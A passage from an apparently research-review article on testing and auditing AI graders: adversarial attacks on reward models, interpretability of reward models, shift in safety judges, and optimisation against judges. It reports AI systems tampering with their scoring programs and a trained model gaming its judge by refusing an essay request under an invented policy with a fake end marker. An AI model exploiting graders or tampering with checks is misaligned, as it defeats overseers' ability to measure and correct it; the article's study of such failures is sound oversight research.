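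The main limitation is the small sample. Twenty-seven people wrote 63 essays on four topics, which is enough to find an obvious weakness but probably not a strange one.

### Training a model to find failures

A model can make far more attempts than a red team, and it doesn't need a theory of how the grader works. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (Bukharin, Qian and colleagues, 2025) presents Adv-RM, which uses reinforcement learning to train a language model as an attacker. An attacker rewarded only for high scores may just learn to write good answers, so Adv-RM adds a second reward model and looks for responses on which the two reward models disagree.

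Let r₁ be the score from the reward model under attack and r₂ the score from the second one, both rescaled to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. For a prompt x and response y, the attacker's reward is

r₁(x, y) − λ × r₂(x, y), if r₁(x, y) > T(x)

r₁(x, y) − C, otherwise

T(x) is the average score the target gives an ordinary model's responses to that prompt. The constant C makes the second case always worse than the first, so the attacker has to keep the target's score above average. The weight λ is usually greater than 1, and Bukharin and colleagues tried 8, 10 and 12.

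With λ = 8, a response that the target scores at 1 and the second model at −2 gives the attacker a reward of 1 + 16 = 17. A response that both models score highly, at 3 and 2, gives it 3 − 16 = −13. Without the threshold, the attacker could get an even higher reward from poor responses that both models score low, since scores of −2 and −4 would give it 30. After training, the researchers keep only responses on which the disagreement is unusually large.

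They tested each part of the method on a reward model whose "true" scores came from another, known reward model. A strict success required an above-average score from the target and a true score far below average. The full method succeeded 93% of the time. The rate fell to 73% without the final filter, to 16% with equal weights on the two models, and to zero without the threshold.

Among ordinary responses, disagreement between reward models had almost no correlation with the true score (−0.05). Among the attacker's responses, where disagreement was much greater, the correlation was −0.70. Disagreement is therefore useful for finding extreme failures, but it wouldn't help an overseer sort ordinary responses by quality.

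Bukharin and colleagues then attacked three leading reward models. An attack succeeded if the reward model scored the attacker's response above an ordinary one but a referee preferred the ordinary one. The referees were two language models and four people. The people judged about 50 pairs for each reward model without knowing which method had produced them.

| Reward model | Weakness | Success: people | Success: DeepSeek-R1 | Success: Llama 405B |
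|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | High scores for repeating the prompt | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | High scores despite gibberish in the middle of a long answer | 83% | 71% | 24% |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | High scores for answers without punctuation | 79% | 76% | 82% |

People and Llama 405B judged the attacks against the 70B model very differently. The researchers suggest that such attacks can fool language-model judges too. If so, an overseer who relied on Llama 405B alone would have thought this reward model much safer than it was.

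Bukharin and colleagues found that each reward model had a different weakness. Attacks transferred weakly when the Skywork model was involved and not at all between the two Nemotron models, although the same company made both. Old attacks are therefore an easy first test for a new grader, but they can't replace an attack designed for that grader.

The researchers also used the failures to repair smaller reward models that they had trained themselves. They added about 1,000 pairs to the training data, each marking an ordinary response as better than an attacker's, and retrained from scratch. After two rounds, their attack no longer worked. Models trained against the repaired reward model kept improving for two to three times as many steps before their quality fell. But the reward model's score on RewardBench, a standard accuracy test, rose only from 83.3 to 84.0, so an overseer could not have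 learned from that test that one version was much more robust.

Adding more than about 1,000 pairs made results worse, perhaps because the attacks were too similar. The whole process took 672 GPU hours, three times as much as ordinary training. The search also depends on the second reward model to detect bad responses, so it will miss any flaw that both models share.

### What an attack finds that a random sample misses

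Random sampling measures how often a grader fails on the outputs it normally receives. An attack looks for a kind of bad output that the grader passes almost every time, even if such outputs are rare. In the invented example of the grader with the rare flaw, an attacker can find that kind of output without knowing the cue.

Suppose an attacker submits 500 deliberately bad answers, 10 of which happen to contain the cue phrase. The grader passes those 10 and 49 of the other 490. The attacker turns each of the 59 passing answers into a new bad answer with similar wording, keeping the phrase if it was there. If each new answer without the phrase again has an independent one-in-ten chance of passing, about 5 of the 49 will pass, along with all 10 that contain the phrase. The phrase was in 2% of the original answers and is now in about two-thirds of those that passed. One more round raises this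 to about 95%.

The attacker has used about 575 queries and no expert labels, since every answer was bad by design. The result is evidence that some bad answers pass reliably, which the grader's 88.2% true negative rate doesn't show. Like a flip rate, the result doesn't measure how often the grader is wrong.

### Recording the effort

The overseer learns little from a successful attack without knowing how hard it was. A flaw that a student can find in an afternoon is more urgent than one that takes a week of computing. The record should include what the attackers could see: only the final verdict, the exact score, the judge's prompt, or the grader's internals. It should also include the number of queries, the time before the first success, and the attackers' skill and computing budget.

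| Attack | Access | Effort |
|---|---|---|
| E-rater challenge | Description of the scorer and some of its cue words | 27 people, 63 essays |
| Null models (AlpacaEval 2.0) | Queries to the judge, but not its internals or the test questions | A hand-designed reply, then 384 search steps using 10 public prompts |
| Adv-RM | Scores from the target and a second reward model | About 192 GPU hours to train one attacker |

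Time to first failure needs a careful definition, because most graders make ordinary mistakes. The invented grader passes about one in ten bad answers without the cue, so even an unskilled attacker would succeed after roughly ten tries. Failure is better defined as the attacker finding a method that works repeatedly on new questions. The chance of getting at least nine of ten new bad answers past this grader by luck is about one in 100 million. The overseer should record how many queries it took to find such a method, including failed attempts.

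### Would a real model write that?

Critics object that attacks find bizarre inputs that no real model would produce. For example, an answer with gibberish in the middle may fool a reward model, but a developer whose chatbot never writes gibberish might reasonably decide to work on other problems first.

Bukharin and colleagues have some evidence that ordinary training, even when it goes on too long, mostly does not reach the failures that Adv-RM finds by looking for them. For comparison, they trained a model to get high scores from the target alone, and continued for three times as long as the training that gave the best results. Human referees judged only 18% to 24% of its responses to be successful attacks. In their experiment with known true scores, this model often wrote good answers with minor quirks, such as too much formatting.

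Yet removing those failures let later training runs go longer before quality fell, which suggests that some of the bizarre examples are related to flaws that ordinary training exploits. The nearly empty replies that Zhao and colleagues tested are a clearer case. A model in training had produced some of them before anyone thought of using them as a test, even though they look like an attacker's invention.

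Agents also attack graders without being told to. Buntz cites a 2025 finding by METR, which evaluates AI systems, that OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes tampered with the programs that scored them. On certain tasks where the model could see the scoring function, it did so in every run.

The objection is strongest for a grader that only measures the replies of a finished chatbot whose developer has nothing to gain from cheating. It is much weaker when students or developers benefit from a higher score, or when a training process optimizes for one. An overseer can make the results more relevant by estimating how likely the model under test is to write each successful attack. The overseer can then postpone fixing failures that the model would almost never trigger, unless that model is about to be trained on the grader's scores.

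## The case for examining the grader's internals

Tests of a grader's behaviour cover only the inputs that somebody chose, sampled or searched for. An overseer who has the grader's weights can also inspect the calculation that turns an answer into a score. If a phrase raises the score, some part of that calculation must respond to the phrase, and the overseer might find that part without guessing the phrase first.

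Researchers who favour examining a grader's internals hope to learn what it responds to in general, including on outputs nobody has tested it on. They mostly study reward models, because the last step of a reward model is simple enough to write down.

### The last step of a reward model

After processing a prompt and response, a reward model has a list of numbers called the hidden state, typically 4,096 of them in a model with 8 billion parameters. The score r is a weighted sum of these numbers:

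r = w · h

Here h is the hidden state at the last token, and w is a list of weights, set during training, that is the same for every answer. Individual entries of h rarely mean anything to a person, so an overseer can't tell from w alone what the model rewards.

A sparse autoencoder makes the sum easier to read. It learns a large set of directions f₁, f₂, f₃ and so on, one for each feature, and expresses the hidden state as

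h = z₁f₁ + z₂f₂ + … + b + e

The number zᵢ is the activation of feature i, which is zero for most features on any given answer. The constant b is the same for every answer, and e is whatever the autoencoder fails to reproduce. Multiplying everything by w gives the score:

r = z₁(w · f₁) + z₂(w · f₂) + … + w · b + w · e

Each feature therefore contributes its activation times the weight on its direction to the score. Suppose the grader with the rare flaw were a reward model, and one of its features had a weight of 0.4 and responded to the cue phrase with an activation of 3.0. The phrase would add 1.2 to the score. Under the logistic formula for preferences, an answer with the phrase would have a 77% chance of being preferred to an otherwise identical answer without it.

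An overseer who ranks features by their average contribution could easily miss this one, because the phrase appears in 2% of answers and so its average contribution is only 0.024. Ranking features by their largest contribution to any single answer would put it much nearer the top.

The leftover term w · e can also contain a cue. Training keeps the reconstruction error e small overall, but even a small error can noticeably change the score if it lies along w. The formula also holds only when the autoencoder is applied to the same hidden state that w multiplies. If it is applied to an earlier layer, the later layers transform the features before they reach the score, so researchers have to measure a feature's effect by changing its activation and rerunning the model.

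### Sparse autoencoders on reward models

In *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025) avoided both problems by building the autoencoder into the grader. They trained it on activations from the middle layer of a Llama 3 model, using only the last token of each sentence so that the features would reflect whole sentences more than single words. They then discarded the layers above the middle one and trained a weight for each feature on about 80,000 preference pairs. The score of the resulting model, SARM, is exactly the sum of each feature's activation times its weight. The larger version has 65,536 features, and at most 192 are active for any answer.

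GPT-4o described the features after reading passages that activated them. A feature described as calculations and programming had a weight of +0.00080, and one described as harmful actions and advice had a weight of −0.00088, both in the expected direction. But a feature described as ethical considerations, with a weight of +0.00071, also activated on a stock closing line that invited further questions. Given the "Hope this helps!" result, an overseer would want to check whether this feature raises the score for ethical content or for a polite ending.

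Zhang and colleagues also changed one of SARM's preferences by multiplying a single weight, that of the feature most associated with safety, by a constant. The scores of good answers to safety questions rose, while other scores hardly moved. Any active feature with a non-zero weight affects SARM's score by design, so the useful finding is that this feature was active mainly on the answers it was supposed to detect.

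SARM scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, higher than every other model in the comparison, including a 70-billion-parameter reward model that scored 72.2. So making the last step readable didn't reduce accuracy in this test. Replacing the trained encoder with a random one lowered the score to 68.4. However, SARM is a new grader, and an overseer who needs to audit an existing one has to add an autoencoder to it.

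Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SAFER*, did this with two small reward models, of 1 billion and 3 billion parameters, which they had trained on about 102,000 preference pairs concerning safety. Their autoencoder had 16,384 features, 64 of them active at a time, and read a layer three-quarters of the way through the model. For each feature, they compared its total activation on preferred responses, h⁺, with its total on rejected ones, h⁻:

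s = (h⁺ − h⁻) / (h⁺ + h⁻ + C)

C is the average of h⁺ + h⁻ over all features, and it keeps rarely active features from getting extreme scores. If C is 100, a feature with totals of 300 and 100 scores 0.4, while one with totals of 3 and 1 scores about 0.02. This is reasonable for finding broad safety features, but it would push a rare cue like the flawed grader's phrase far down the list.

GPT-4o then rated the top features from 1 to 5 for relevance to safety, and Shi and colleagues kept 32 that got a 5. On a random sample of 500 features, GPT-4o gave the same rating as people more than 80% of the time and never differed by more than two points.

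They used these 32 features to pick out the training pairs that taught safety most strongly. When they reversed the labels on just 0.5% of the pairs and retrained the smaller model, its accuracy on safety questions fell from 92.3% to 83.1%. Reversing the same number of labels at random did no harm. With 5% of labels reversed, safety accuracy fell to 71.8%, but accuracy on ordinary chat was still 91.3%. When they instead chose the 5% by the size of the reward difference, chat accuracy fell to 57.5%. Using the features to remove the 4% of pairs with the lowest safety scores raised safety accuracy to 94.2%.

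These results show that the features identify safety-related training data, but not that the original reward model used the features to compute its scores. Reversing the labels on safety-related data would damage a retrained model no matter how someone had found that data. Shi and colleagues have only a little evidence on whether the original model used the features. When they multiplied the activation of one feature related to refusing harmful requests by five, the preferred answers' scores rose by an average of 1.04 on 20 safety pairs and 0.02 on 20 chat pairs.

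The study also shows that a feature's description can mislead. The feature with the highest s, at 0.59, was more active in preferred responses, but GPT-4o described it as capturing content that engages in or promotes harmful material. Refusals often name the harm they are refusing to assist, which may explain the mismatch. An overseer who read only the description might conclude that the reward model was rewarding harmful content.

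### Linear probes

A linear probe represents a property someone has named, such as answer length, as a single direction in the grader's hidden states. A common way to compute this direction, p, is to average the hidden states of answers with the property, subtract the average for answers without it, and scale the result to unit norm. For an answer with hidden state h, p · h estimates how strongly the answer has the property.

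An accurate linear probe shows that the hidden state encodes a property, but the grader may not use that property. For example, suppose a hidden state has two entries, the first tracking length and the second tracking correctness, and the grader computes its score with weights w = (0, 1). A linear probe could read off length perfectly, even though length adds nothing to the score.

To find out whether the property matters, researchers can remove its direction from the hidden state and score the answer again:

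h′ = h − (p · h)p

r′ = w · h − (p · h)(w · p)

If w · p is 0, where w is the grader's scoring weights and p is the linear probe's direction, removing p leaves the score the same, however accurate the probe is. Otherwise, the score changes in proportion to how strongly the answer has the property. At the last layer, removing p from every hidden state is the same as removing it once from w, so a successful test also provides a repair that takes little compute. But the repair also removes everything else that the grader encodes along p, including information that helps it judge quality.

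### Biases that yield to removal and biases that resist

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) removed directions from five reward models. One was an older model based on DeBERTa. The other four were recent and mostly near the top of RewardBench 2, and they came from Skywork (three) and the Allen Institute for AI (one).

To test for length bias, Fein and colleagues gave each reward model pairs of solutions to school maths problems, one correct and one incorrect. The correct solution was either concise (about 171 words) or padded (about 477 words), while the incorrect one averaged 184 words. A grader with no length bias would choose the correct solution equally often in both cases. The table shows how often each model chose the correct solution, before and after the researchers removed the length direction.

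| Reward model | Concise, before | Concise, after | Padded, before | Padded, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 45.8% | 83.7% | 46.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 78.9% | 67.5% | 75.9% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.4% |
| Ai2-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 81.9% | 56.2% | 75.5% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 75.3% | 67.7% | 69.8% |

The older model did no better than chance when the solutions were similar in length, so its 83.7% came from scoring longer text higher. The recent models scored shorter text higher, perhaps because their developers had tried to train away the usual bias toward length. Removing the direction closed much of the gap for three of them but left a gap of 3 to 6 points. For Skywork-Llama-8B, the improvement was too small to be statistically significant.

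All five models also penalised hedging. Adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to correct answers lowered accuracy by an average of 22.6 points, and removing a hedging direction nearly eliminated the penalty. Ideally, a grader should still score direct answers higher when they are right and hedged answers higher when they are wrong. On maths questions, Skywork-Llama-8B scored the direct version of the correct answer higher every time, whether or not it could identify that answer. After the direction was removed, it did so 60% of the time when it could identify the answer and 51% when it could not, which is close to an even split. The repair worked better on general-knowledge questions, where the figures were 65% and 34%.

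Another experiment shows more clearly that removal can destroy useful information. Fein and colleagues labeled each answer as low, medium or high confidence, then checked whether the label a model scored highest matched its accuracy. Removing the confidence directions raised the correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 for Skywork-Qwen-8B but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 for Skywork-Llama-8B. Removing only half of each component left the second model's correlation unchanged.

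Results for position were similarly uneven. On multiple-choice maths questions, the standard deviation of the older model's accuracy across positions of the correct option fell from 27.7 points to 4.3 after the repair. For Skywork-Llama-8B, it was 7.6 before and 7.7 after.

This treatment did not work well for agreement with the user. Fein and colleagues took questions that each model could answer and added a wrong suggestion from the user. The models then preferred the user's wrong answer in 24% to 63% of cases. Removing an agreement direction from Skywork-Qwen-8B lowered this rate from 36.5% to 16.0% on one set of questions. But it also lowered how often a correct suggestion fixed the model's own mistake, from 57.0% to 16.8%. On maths questions, the Ai2 model preferred wrong suggestions even more often after the removal. The direction apparently helps these models recognise good suggestions,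 as well as making them favour agreement with the user.

Fein and colleagues also classify sensitivity to writing style as resistant to removal. Rewards were weakly correlated with how typical a response was of a particular language model, with correlations of about 0.1 on average and 0.37 at most. Their evidence for resistance is that linear classifiers could only partly separate the styles, and removing one direction from the activations did not consistently make the styles harder to separate. This tests what the activations encode, so it is weaker evidence than measuring how the score changes.

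The repairs did little damage to general accuracy. Removing the position, length, hedging and confidence directions together lowered the average RewardBench 2 score from 70.1% to 69.3%. When the reward models picked the best of 64 solutions to maths problems, removing the length direction raised average accuracy from 62.1% to 62.8%, though nearly all of the gain came from the older model. These results don't show whether such repairs last when a model trains against the repaired grader.

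### Editing neurons

Researchers can edit single neurons as well as directions, which combine many numbers in the network. In *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026) chose five cues that a program can count: length, paragraph breaks, words shared with the prompt, exclamation marks and bold text. On 500 validation examples, they correlated every neuron's activation with the amount of each cue and selected the neurons with the strongest positive and negative correlations.

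Whenever the grader scored an answer, they replaced these neurons' activations with the median values from the validation examples. They compared two answers x₁ and x₂ by

r(x₁, m*) − r(x₂, m*)

where m* stands for the fixed activations. Differences between the answers can still affect the score through the rest of the network, but no longer through the selected neurons. The edit covered 1.7% of the neurons in a reward model with 2 billion parameters and 0.085% in one with 7 billion.

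The neuron edit had little effect on accuracy. It raised RewardBench accuracy from 89.0% to 89.1% for the smaller model and from 86.7% to 86.8% for the larger one. When the better answer was the shorter one, the edit raised the larger model's accuracy from 77.9% to 78.0%, while subtracting 0.001 from the score for each character raised it to 85.1%. But on pairs from another benchmark in which the better answer also had the more elaborate style, this length penalty lowered accuracy from 88.4% to 82.4%, while the neuron edit raised it slightly to 89.0%.

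The edit probably caused no such trade-off in the larger model because it changed very little, though Shinoda and colleagues present the lack of a trade-off as the advantage of their method. When labelling new preference data, the larger model chose the longer answer 63.2% of the time before the edit and 63.4% after it. The smaller model's rate fell from 54.9% to 51.7%. A version of Llama 3 trained on the edited smaller model's labels had a length-adjusted win rate of 41.9% on AlpacaEval, compared with 37.5% without the edit.

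The selected neurons were mostly in the early layers, which suggests that these networks process surface features before they process much of the meaning. An overseer could look for similar cues in those layers. But the method needs a formula for every cue, so it can only repair a grader whose cues somebody already knows.

### Features that miss their own concept

An autoencoder feature may activate only on harmful requests and still fail to activate on many of them. An overseer who sees that the feature is inactive could therefore wrongly conclude that the grader has not detected any harm.

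Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, measured how often this happens in an autoencoder for the language model Gemma 2 2B. For each feature, they collected 15 passages that activated it and asked GPT-4.1 mini to write ten similar ones. They didn't give GPT-4.1 mini a description of the feature, because a bad description could have caused failures even for a reliable feature.

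Most features activated on most of the new passages. But among 1,347 features that an automated test had rated as easy to interpret, 82 activated on at most half of the passages, and 23 on at most a fifth. To check that the passages were fair tests, people compared 62 that had failed to activate the feature with the originals, without knowing which passages had failed. They judged 79% of these indistinguishable from the originals, compared with 83% of passages that had activated the feature.

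About 6% of these readable features were therefore unreliable, which is low enough for the method to remain useful. The true share could be higher, because Tian and colleagues excluded 79% of the features they sampled for being too rare or for not activating reliably on shortened versions of their own examples. Larger autoencoders also had less reliable features on average. One known cause is that a specific feature can replace a general one. For example, a mathematics feature may not activate on algebra because an algebra feature activates instead. Graders may differ from Gemma, but an overseer can run the same test on a grader's autoencoder before relying on it.

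### Features that track something else

A feature can also activate reliably on something other than what its name suggests. In *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound*, Nagilla, Manta and colleagues (2026) trained an autoencoder on the activations that 1,000 high-reward and 1,000 low-reward solutions produced in Llama 3.1 8B. A subset of the features separated the two groups very well, scoring 0.79 on a scale where 1 is perfect separation and 0 means that the groups overlap. These could easily have been mislabelled as features of good reasoning.

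The high-reward solutions were also longer, with a median of 1,211 words compared with 453 for the low-reward solutions, and 99% of them put the final answer in a box, compared with 69%. Nagilla and colleagues trained a classifier on just three facts about each solution: its length, whether it had a boxed answer, and whether it had properly closed its reasoning section. Without any information about the reasoning, this classifier ranked a random high-reward solution above a random low-reward one about 70% of the time. A classifier using the words of the solutions did so about 84% of the time.

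They conclude that the features mostly reflect whether a solution is complete. That may be too specific, since the word-based classifier did almost as well after they removed the formatting cues, and the 70% figure is very uncertain. The separation of 0.79 is also inflated, because they chose features that separated these same solutions well. All the features together scored 0.005, and an autoencoder trained on ordinary text found no separation either. They studied a language model's activations, not a grader's, but anyone who names a grader's features by comparing high- and low-scoring answers could make the same mistake.

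Counterfactual pairs can test whether a feature's name is accurate. An overseer could remove the box around the answer in a correct solution, or add one to a badly reasoned solution, and see which change affects the feature. Independent blind tests of tools that explain a model's internals would provide a broader check.

### Graders that an overseer cannot open

Examining a grader's internals requires access to its weights. Many language-model judges, including the GPT and Claude models, run on their developers' servers, and users see only the output. Fein and colleagues suspected that reward models might also be sensitive to the writing styles of OpenAI and Anthropic models, but could not check because they had no access to those models' word probabilities.

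The need for a grader's weights matters less in training, where a developer usually has the weights of its own reward model. An outside overseer could ask the developer to run the analysis, or choose a grader with public weights. Even with the weights, a judge that writes reasons before its verdict is harder to analyze. It produces hundreds of tokens, each affecting those that follow, so examining its last step explains much less than it would for a reward model.

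Access to a grader's weights doesn't guarantee finding the features that drive its scores. Wang and colleagues had less success with sparse autoencoders than with inputs and scores alone. This may be partly because a proposer suggests cues in plain words that a rewriting model can test immediately, while an autoencoder produces thousands of features that someone has to interpret before testing them.

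An autoencoder could still help find a rare cue, because looking for large contributions requires no expert labels. Among 9,000 unlabelled answers, about 180 would contain the flawed grader's phrase. If the autoencoder had a feature for that phrase, sorting all the answers by the feature's contribution would put those 180 at the top. The overseer could then read a few, notice the phrase and test its effect by adding it to other answers. If the autoencoder had no such feature, the phrase's effect would be spread across other features or included in the leftover term, and the overseer might never see it.

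## Does measured accuracy hold for new and optimised outputs?

Experts can only label outputs that already exist, but an overseer usually wants to know how accurate a grader will be on outputs nobody has produced yet.

Researchers who rely on labelled samples think the solution is simply to label a new random sample whenever the outputs change. Critics agree when outputs change by accident, but argue that optimisation can multiply errors that were too rare to appear in the last sample.

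### When the cue spreads

Suppose the flawed grader's cue phrase spreads from 2% of answers to 40%, perhaps because a new model often uses it. Half of the answers are still good, whether or not they contain the phrase. The grader passes every answer that contains the phrase and half of the others, so its pass rate rises from 51% to 0.4 × 100% + 0.6 × 50% = 70%.

An overseer who still relies on the original 1,000 labels will correct this figure with the old error rates:

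(0.70 + 0.882 − 1) / (0.902 + 0.882 − 1) = 0.582 / 0.784 = 0.74

The true share of good answers is still 50%, so the corrected estimate is slightly worse than the raw pass rate. It is wrong by 24 points, but if the grader scored 9,000 new answers, the usual formula would give a 95% margin of only about 2.9 points either way. The overseer could not detect the error from the calculation.

| | Original answers | After the phrase spreads |
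|---|---|---|
| Answers with the phrase | 2% | 40% |
| True positive rate | 90.2% | 94% |
| True negative rate | 88.2% | 54% |
| Pass rate | 51% | 70% |
| Corrected with the original error rates | 50% | 74% |
| Corrected with fresh error rates | 50% | 50% |

Labelling a random sample of the current answers gives the correct share of good answers, since (0.70 + 0.54 − 1) / (0.94 + 0.54 − 1) = 0.50. A sample of 100 is enough to show that the old correction is wrong, because experts would find about 50 good answers where it predicts 74, and chance would almost never produce a gap that large. But the grader has become much less useful. With prediction-powered inference, 1,000 fresh labels and 9,000 unlabelled answers now give about as precise an estimate as 1,330 labels alone, compared with 2,240 before the shift.

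The overseer needs new labels only because they don't know about the phrase. If they did, they could get the same new error rates from the old answers by giving 40% of the weight to those with the phrase and 60% to those without, although the figures for answers with the phrase would depend on only ten good and ten bad examples.

The critics' argument depends on how fast a cue can spread. Answers with the phrase pass twice as often as answers without it. If each round of training made the model copy the mix of answers that had passed, without improving its performance on the task, the odds of the phrase appearing would double every round. The phrase would go from 2% of answers to about 40% in five rounds, so labels from before the first round would be badly out of date. A phrase that started in one answer in 1,000 would reach about half of all answers in ten rounds, and a random sample of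 1,000 answers taken at the start would have had a 37% chance of missing it entirely.

### New models, attacks and users

Safety judges are a useful test of shift because researchers apply the same few judges to many models. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) examines how well they do when someone is trying to make the model misbehave. The researchers put 100 harmful requests from the HarmBench benchmark to four open-weight models using five methods. One repeated the request and sampled many answers. Another, called best-of-N, tried up to 10,000 versions of the request with random changes to the characters and looked for the output that a judge rated most harmful. The other three optimised a string of extra text or had a second model rewrite the request.

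People rated 6,642 of the outputs from 1 (clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and the researchers labelled outputs rated 3 or higher as harmful. They then compared these labels with the verdicts of four judges on 2,746 outputs. For each combination of method and model, half of these outputs were harmful.

Many of the accuracies were close to 50%. HarmBench's classifier correctly judged 45% of Llama 3.1 8B's answers to plain requests and 58% of Gemma 27B's, so its accuracy on one model was a poor estimate of its accuracy on the other. Accuracy also varied with the topic and the request. Choosing a different threshold for "harmful" would not have helped much. On Llama's outputs, the judge JailJudge had an AUROC between 0.48 and 0.64, depending on the attack. AUROC is the chance that a judge scores a random harmful output above a random harmless one, and guessing gives 0.5.

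Combining judges did not solve the problem either. On several requests, the four judges agreed almost unanimously and were consistently wrong. Judges with overall accuracy of 51% to 59% were right on only 17% to 30% of the outputs that every other judge misjudged. If their errors had been independent, their accuracy on those outputs would have been about the same as their overall accuracy.

These results look worse for the judges than they should, because of how the researchers chose which outputs to label. To save money, they labelled only outputs that another judge, StrongREJECT, had already flagged as harmful. People rated 1,437 of these harmful and 5,205 harmless, so only about 22% of the flags were correct. (The published text attaches the two percentages to the wrong groups.)

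Most failed attacks end in an obvious refusal, which almost any judge would classify correctly, and this selection removed nearly all of them. Suppose 9,000 of 10,000 outputs are obvious refusals that a judge always gets right, and people label only the other 1,000, of which it gets 55% right. Its accuracy is 95.5% on all the outputs but barely above chance on the labelled ones. The researchers also had no comparison set of ordinary outputs selected in the same way, so the attacks may not be the main reason for the low accuracy. The variation between models and attacks within the selected outputs is better evidence of shift.

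The selection weakens another of the study's conclusions much less, that attacks can appear to succeed by fooling a judge. A reported success is by definition an output that some judge flagged, so this conclusion depends on how accurate the flags are. In one comparison, best-of-N had the highest reported success rate of any attack, but the lowest after the researchers multiplied each rate by the share of flags that people confirmed. Best-of-N samples thousands of outputs, which gives a judge thousands of chances to flag one wrongly. The researchers also found no clear tendency for outputs to become more harmful as the attacks progressed, but they included only flagged outputs, which would hide some early increase in harmfulness.

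*A Coin Flip for Safety* can't show how many harmful outputs StrongREJECT missed, because nobody labelled the outputs that this judge rated safe. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour et al., 2025) examined misses in commonly used safety judges. Changes such as a different writing style raised a judge's miss rate, the share of harmful outputs it classified as safe, by up to 24 percentage points on the same dataset. Attacks on the outputs made some judges classify every harmful output as safe. An overseer who corrected only for false alarms would therefore still rely on an unstable miss rate.

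Reward models have a similar weakness when they meet unfamiliar preferences. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, trained the same small reward model 25 times on different subsets of a dataset. Each preference pair was in the training data for 20 runs and left out of the other five, along with everything else from the same user. For each pair, they compared the average probability that the model gave to the human's choice in the two situations:

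memorisation = average when the pair was in training − average when it was not

A pair with averages of 0.95 and 0.60 would have a memorisation score of 0.35. Most pairs had high averages both times, so the reward models generalised. Verhoeven and colleagues then fitted a second model to find which features of a pair predicted the results.

In the first dataset, which had replies from 21 language models, the strongest predictor was which model had written each reply. The reward models had learned to recognise the style of models that people usually liked. When someone preferred a reply from a less popular model, the reward models did moderately worse on pairs they had trained on and much worse on unseen pairs. On unseen pairs, they also relied too heavily on length and on whether a reply complied with the request.

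In the second dataset, the reward models did much worse on unseen pairs from people with at most a secondary education. Nearly all of these people had joined in a second wave of recruitment, though their English and topics were no different from other users'. An overseer could easily cause this kind of shift by accident when recruiting more users.

The experiments used a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, and a smaller set of runs with a larger Llama model led to the same conclusions. The predictors are associated with scores, but this doesn't prove that changing a reply's style would change its score. They do suggest caution about new models in particular. A reward model that has learned which models' writing people like can't use that knowledge to score replies from a model released after the reward model's training data was collected, and may rely on cruder cues instead.

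### Training against a judge

In 2022, Gao, Schulman and Hilton studied the effect of continued optimisation against a learned reward. Human labels were too expensive to collect at every step, so they used one reward model as a stand-in for human judgement and trained smaller reward models on its labels. As they optimised a language model against a smaller reward model, the smaller model's score kept rising, but the stand-in's score rose at first and then fell.

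*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) repeated this design with modern judges. The reference judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, which scored answers from 0 to 9. The researchers trained smaller judges on about 164,000 of its scores, some to give a score immediately and others to reason first. They then trained three language models for up to 1,200 steps on the smaller judges' scores, and used the reference judge to score the three models' answers to 1,000 held-out prompts.

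All the models trained with non-reasoning judges followed the 2022 pattern. Most eventually got the maximum score from the judge they trained on, while their scores from the reference judge collapsed. A larger judge delayed the collapse, but neither that nor a penalty for drifting from the starting model prevented it. The models trained with reasoning judges seemed to do far better, as their scores from the reference judge rose throughout training and jumped after about 700 to 1,000 steps.

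| Judge used for training | Agreement with the reference judge (100 is perfect) | Reference judge's scores by the end of training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Collapsed |
| Qwen3-14B, no reasoning, with the reference judge's rubrics | 89.7 | Collapsed |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning learned by reinforcement alone | 86.0 | Collapsed |
| Qwen3-4B, reasoning copied from the reference judge | 85.9 | High |
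| Qwen3-8B, reasoning copied from the reference judge | 89.3 | High |

Agreement on held-out answers did not predict which judges would fail in training. The judge with the highest agreement in the table was one of those that failed, and of two judges whose agreement differed by 0.1 points, one failed and the other did not.

Then Liu and colleagues read the high-scoring answers. When asked for a 350-word essay on habits that lead to success, the trained Llama 3.1 8B model refused, claiming that platform policy forbade essays. It printed a marker suggesting the answer had ended, added a note praising the refusal, and invented a policy that banned exactly this request. It used the same strategy in every example they inspected, more than 100 in all. The researchers had already written the judge's instructions to resist such tricks, and further changes aimed at this one did not stop it.

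The trick also worked with a new format and a judge that was not used in training. On the Arena-Hard-V2 benchmark, GPT-4.1 compares pairs of answers. The trained model won about 90% of its creative-writing comparisons against Gemini 2.0 Flash, which put it above Gemini 2.5 and just behind OpenAI's o3. It scored only 39% on difficult general prompts, but a version trained with a pairwise judge scored 86%. The models that started from Qwen did less well on this benchmark.

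This probably also explains why only some of the reasoning judges seemed to work. The successful ones had learned to imitate the reference judge's reasoning, so an answer that wrongly got a high score from them was likely to get one from the reference judge too. Judges that had learned to reason by themselves made different mistakes, and answers that exploited those mistakes did not get high scores from the reference judge.

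This case gives some support to both sides of the disagreement. The critics were right that accuracy on a fixed sample does little to predict what happens under training. But a person who read ten of the final answers would have seen that they were worthless, so a small random sample with human labels would have exposed the problem. The second language model, used as a cheaper substitute for the expert, failed to do so.

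### Repairing the grader and optimising again

Developers who find that a grader rewards the wrong feature usually correct the grader and resume training. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reward Bias Substitution* that the model may then exploit a different spurious feature, because spurious features tend to occur together.

They trained Llama 3.2 3B on the scores of a leading Skywork reward model, and in some runs subtracted a penalty for length:

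corrected reward = reward − λ × (number of tokens / 100)

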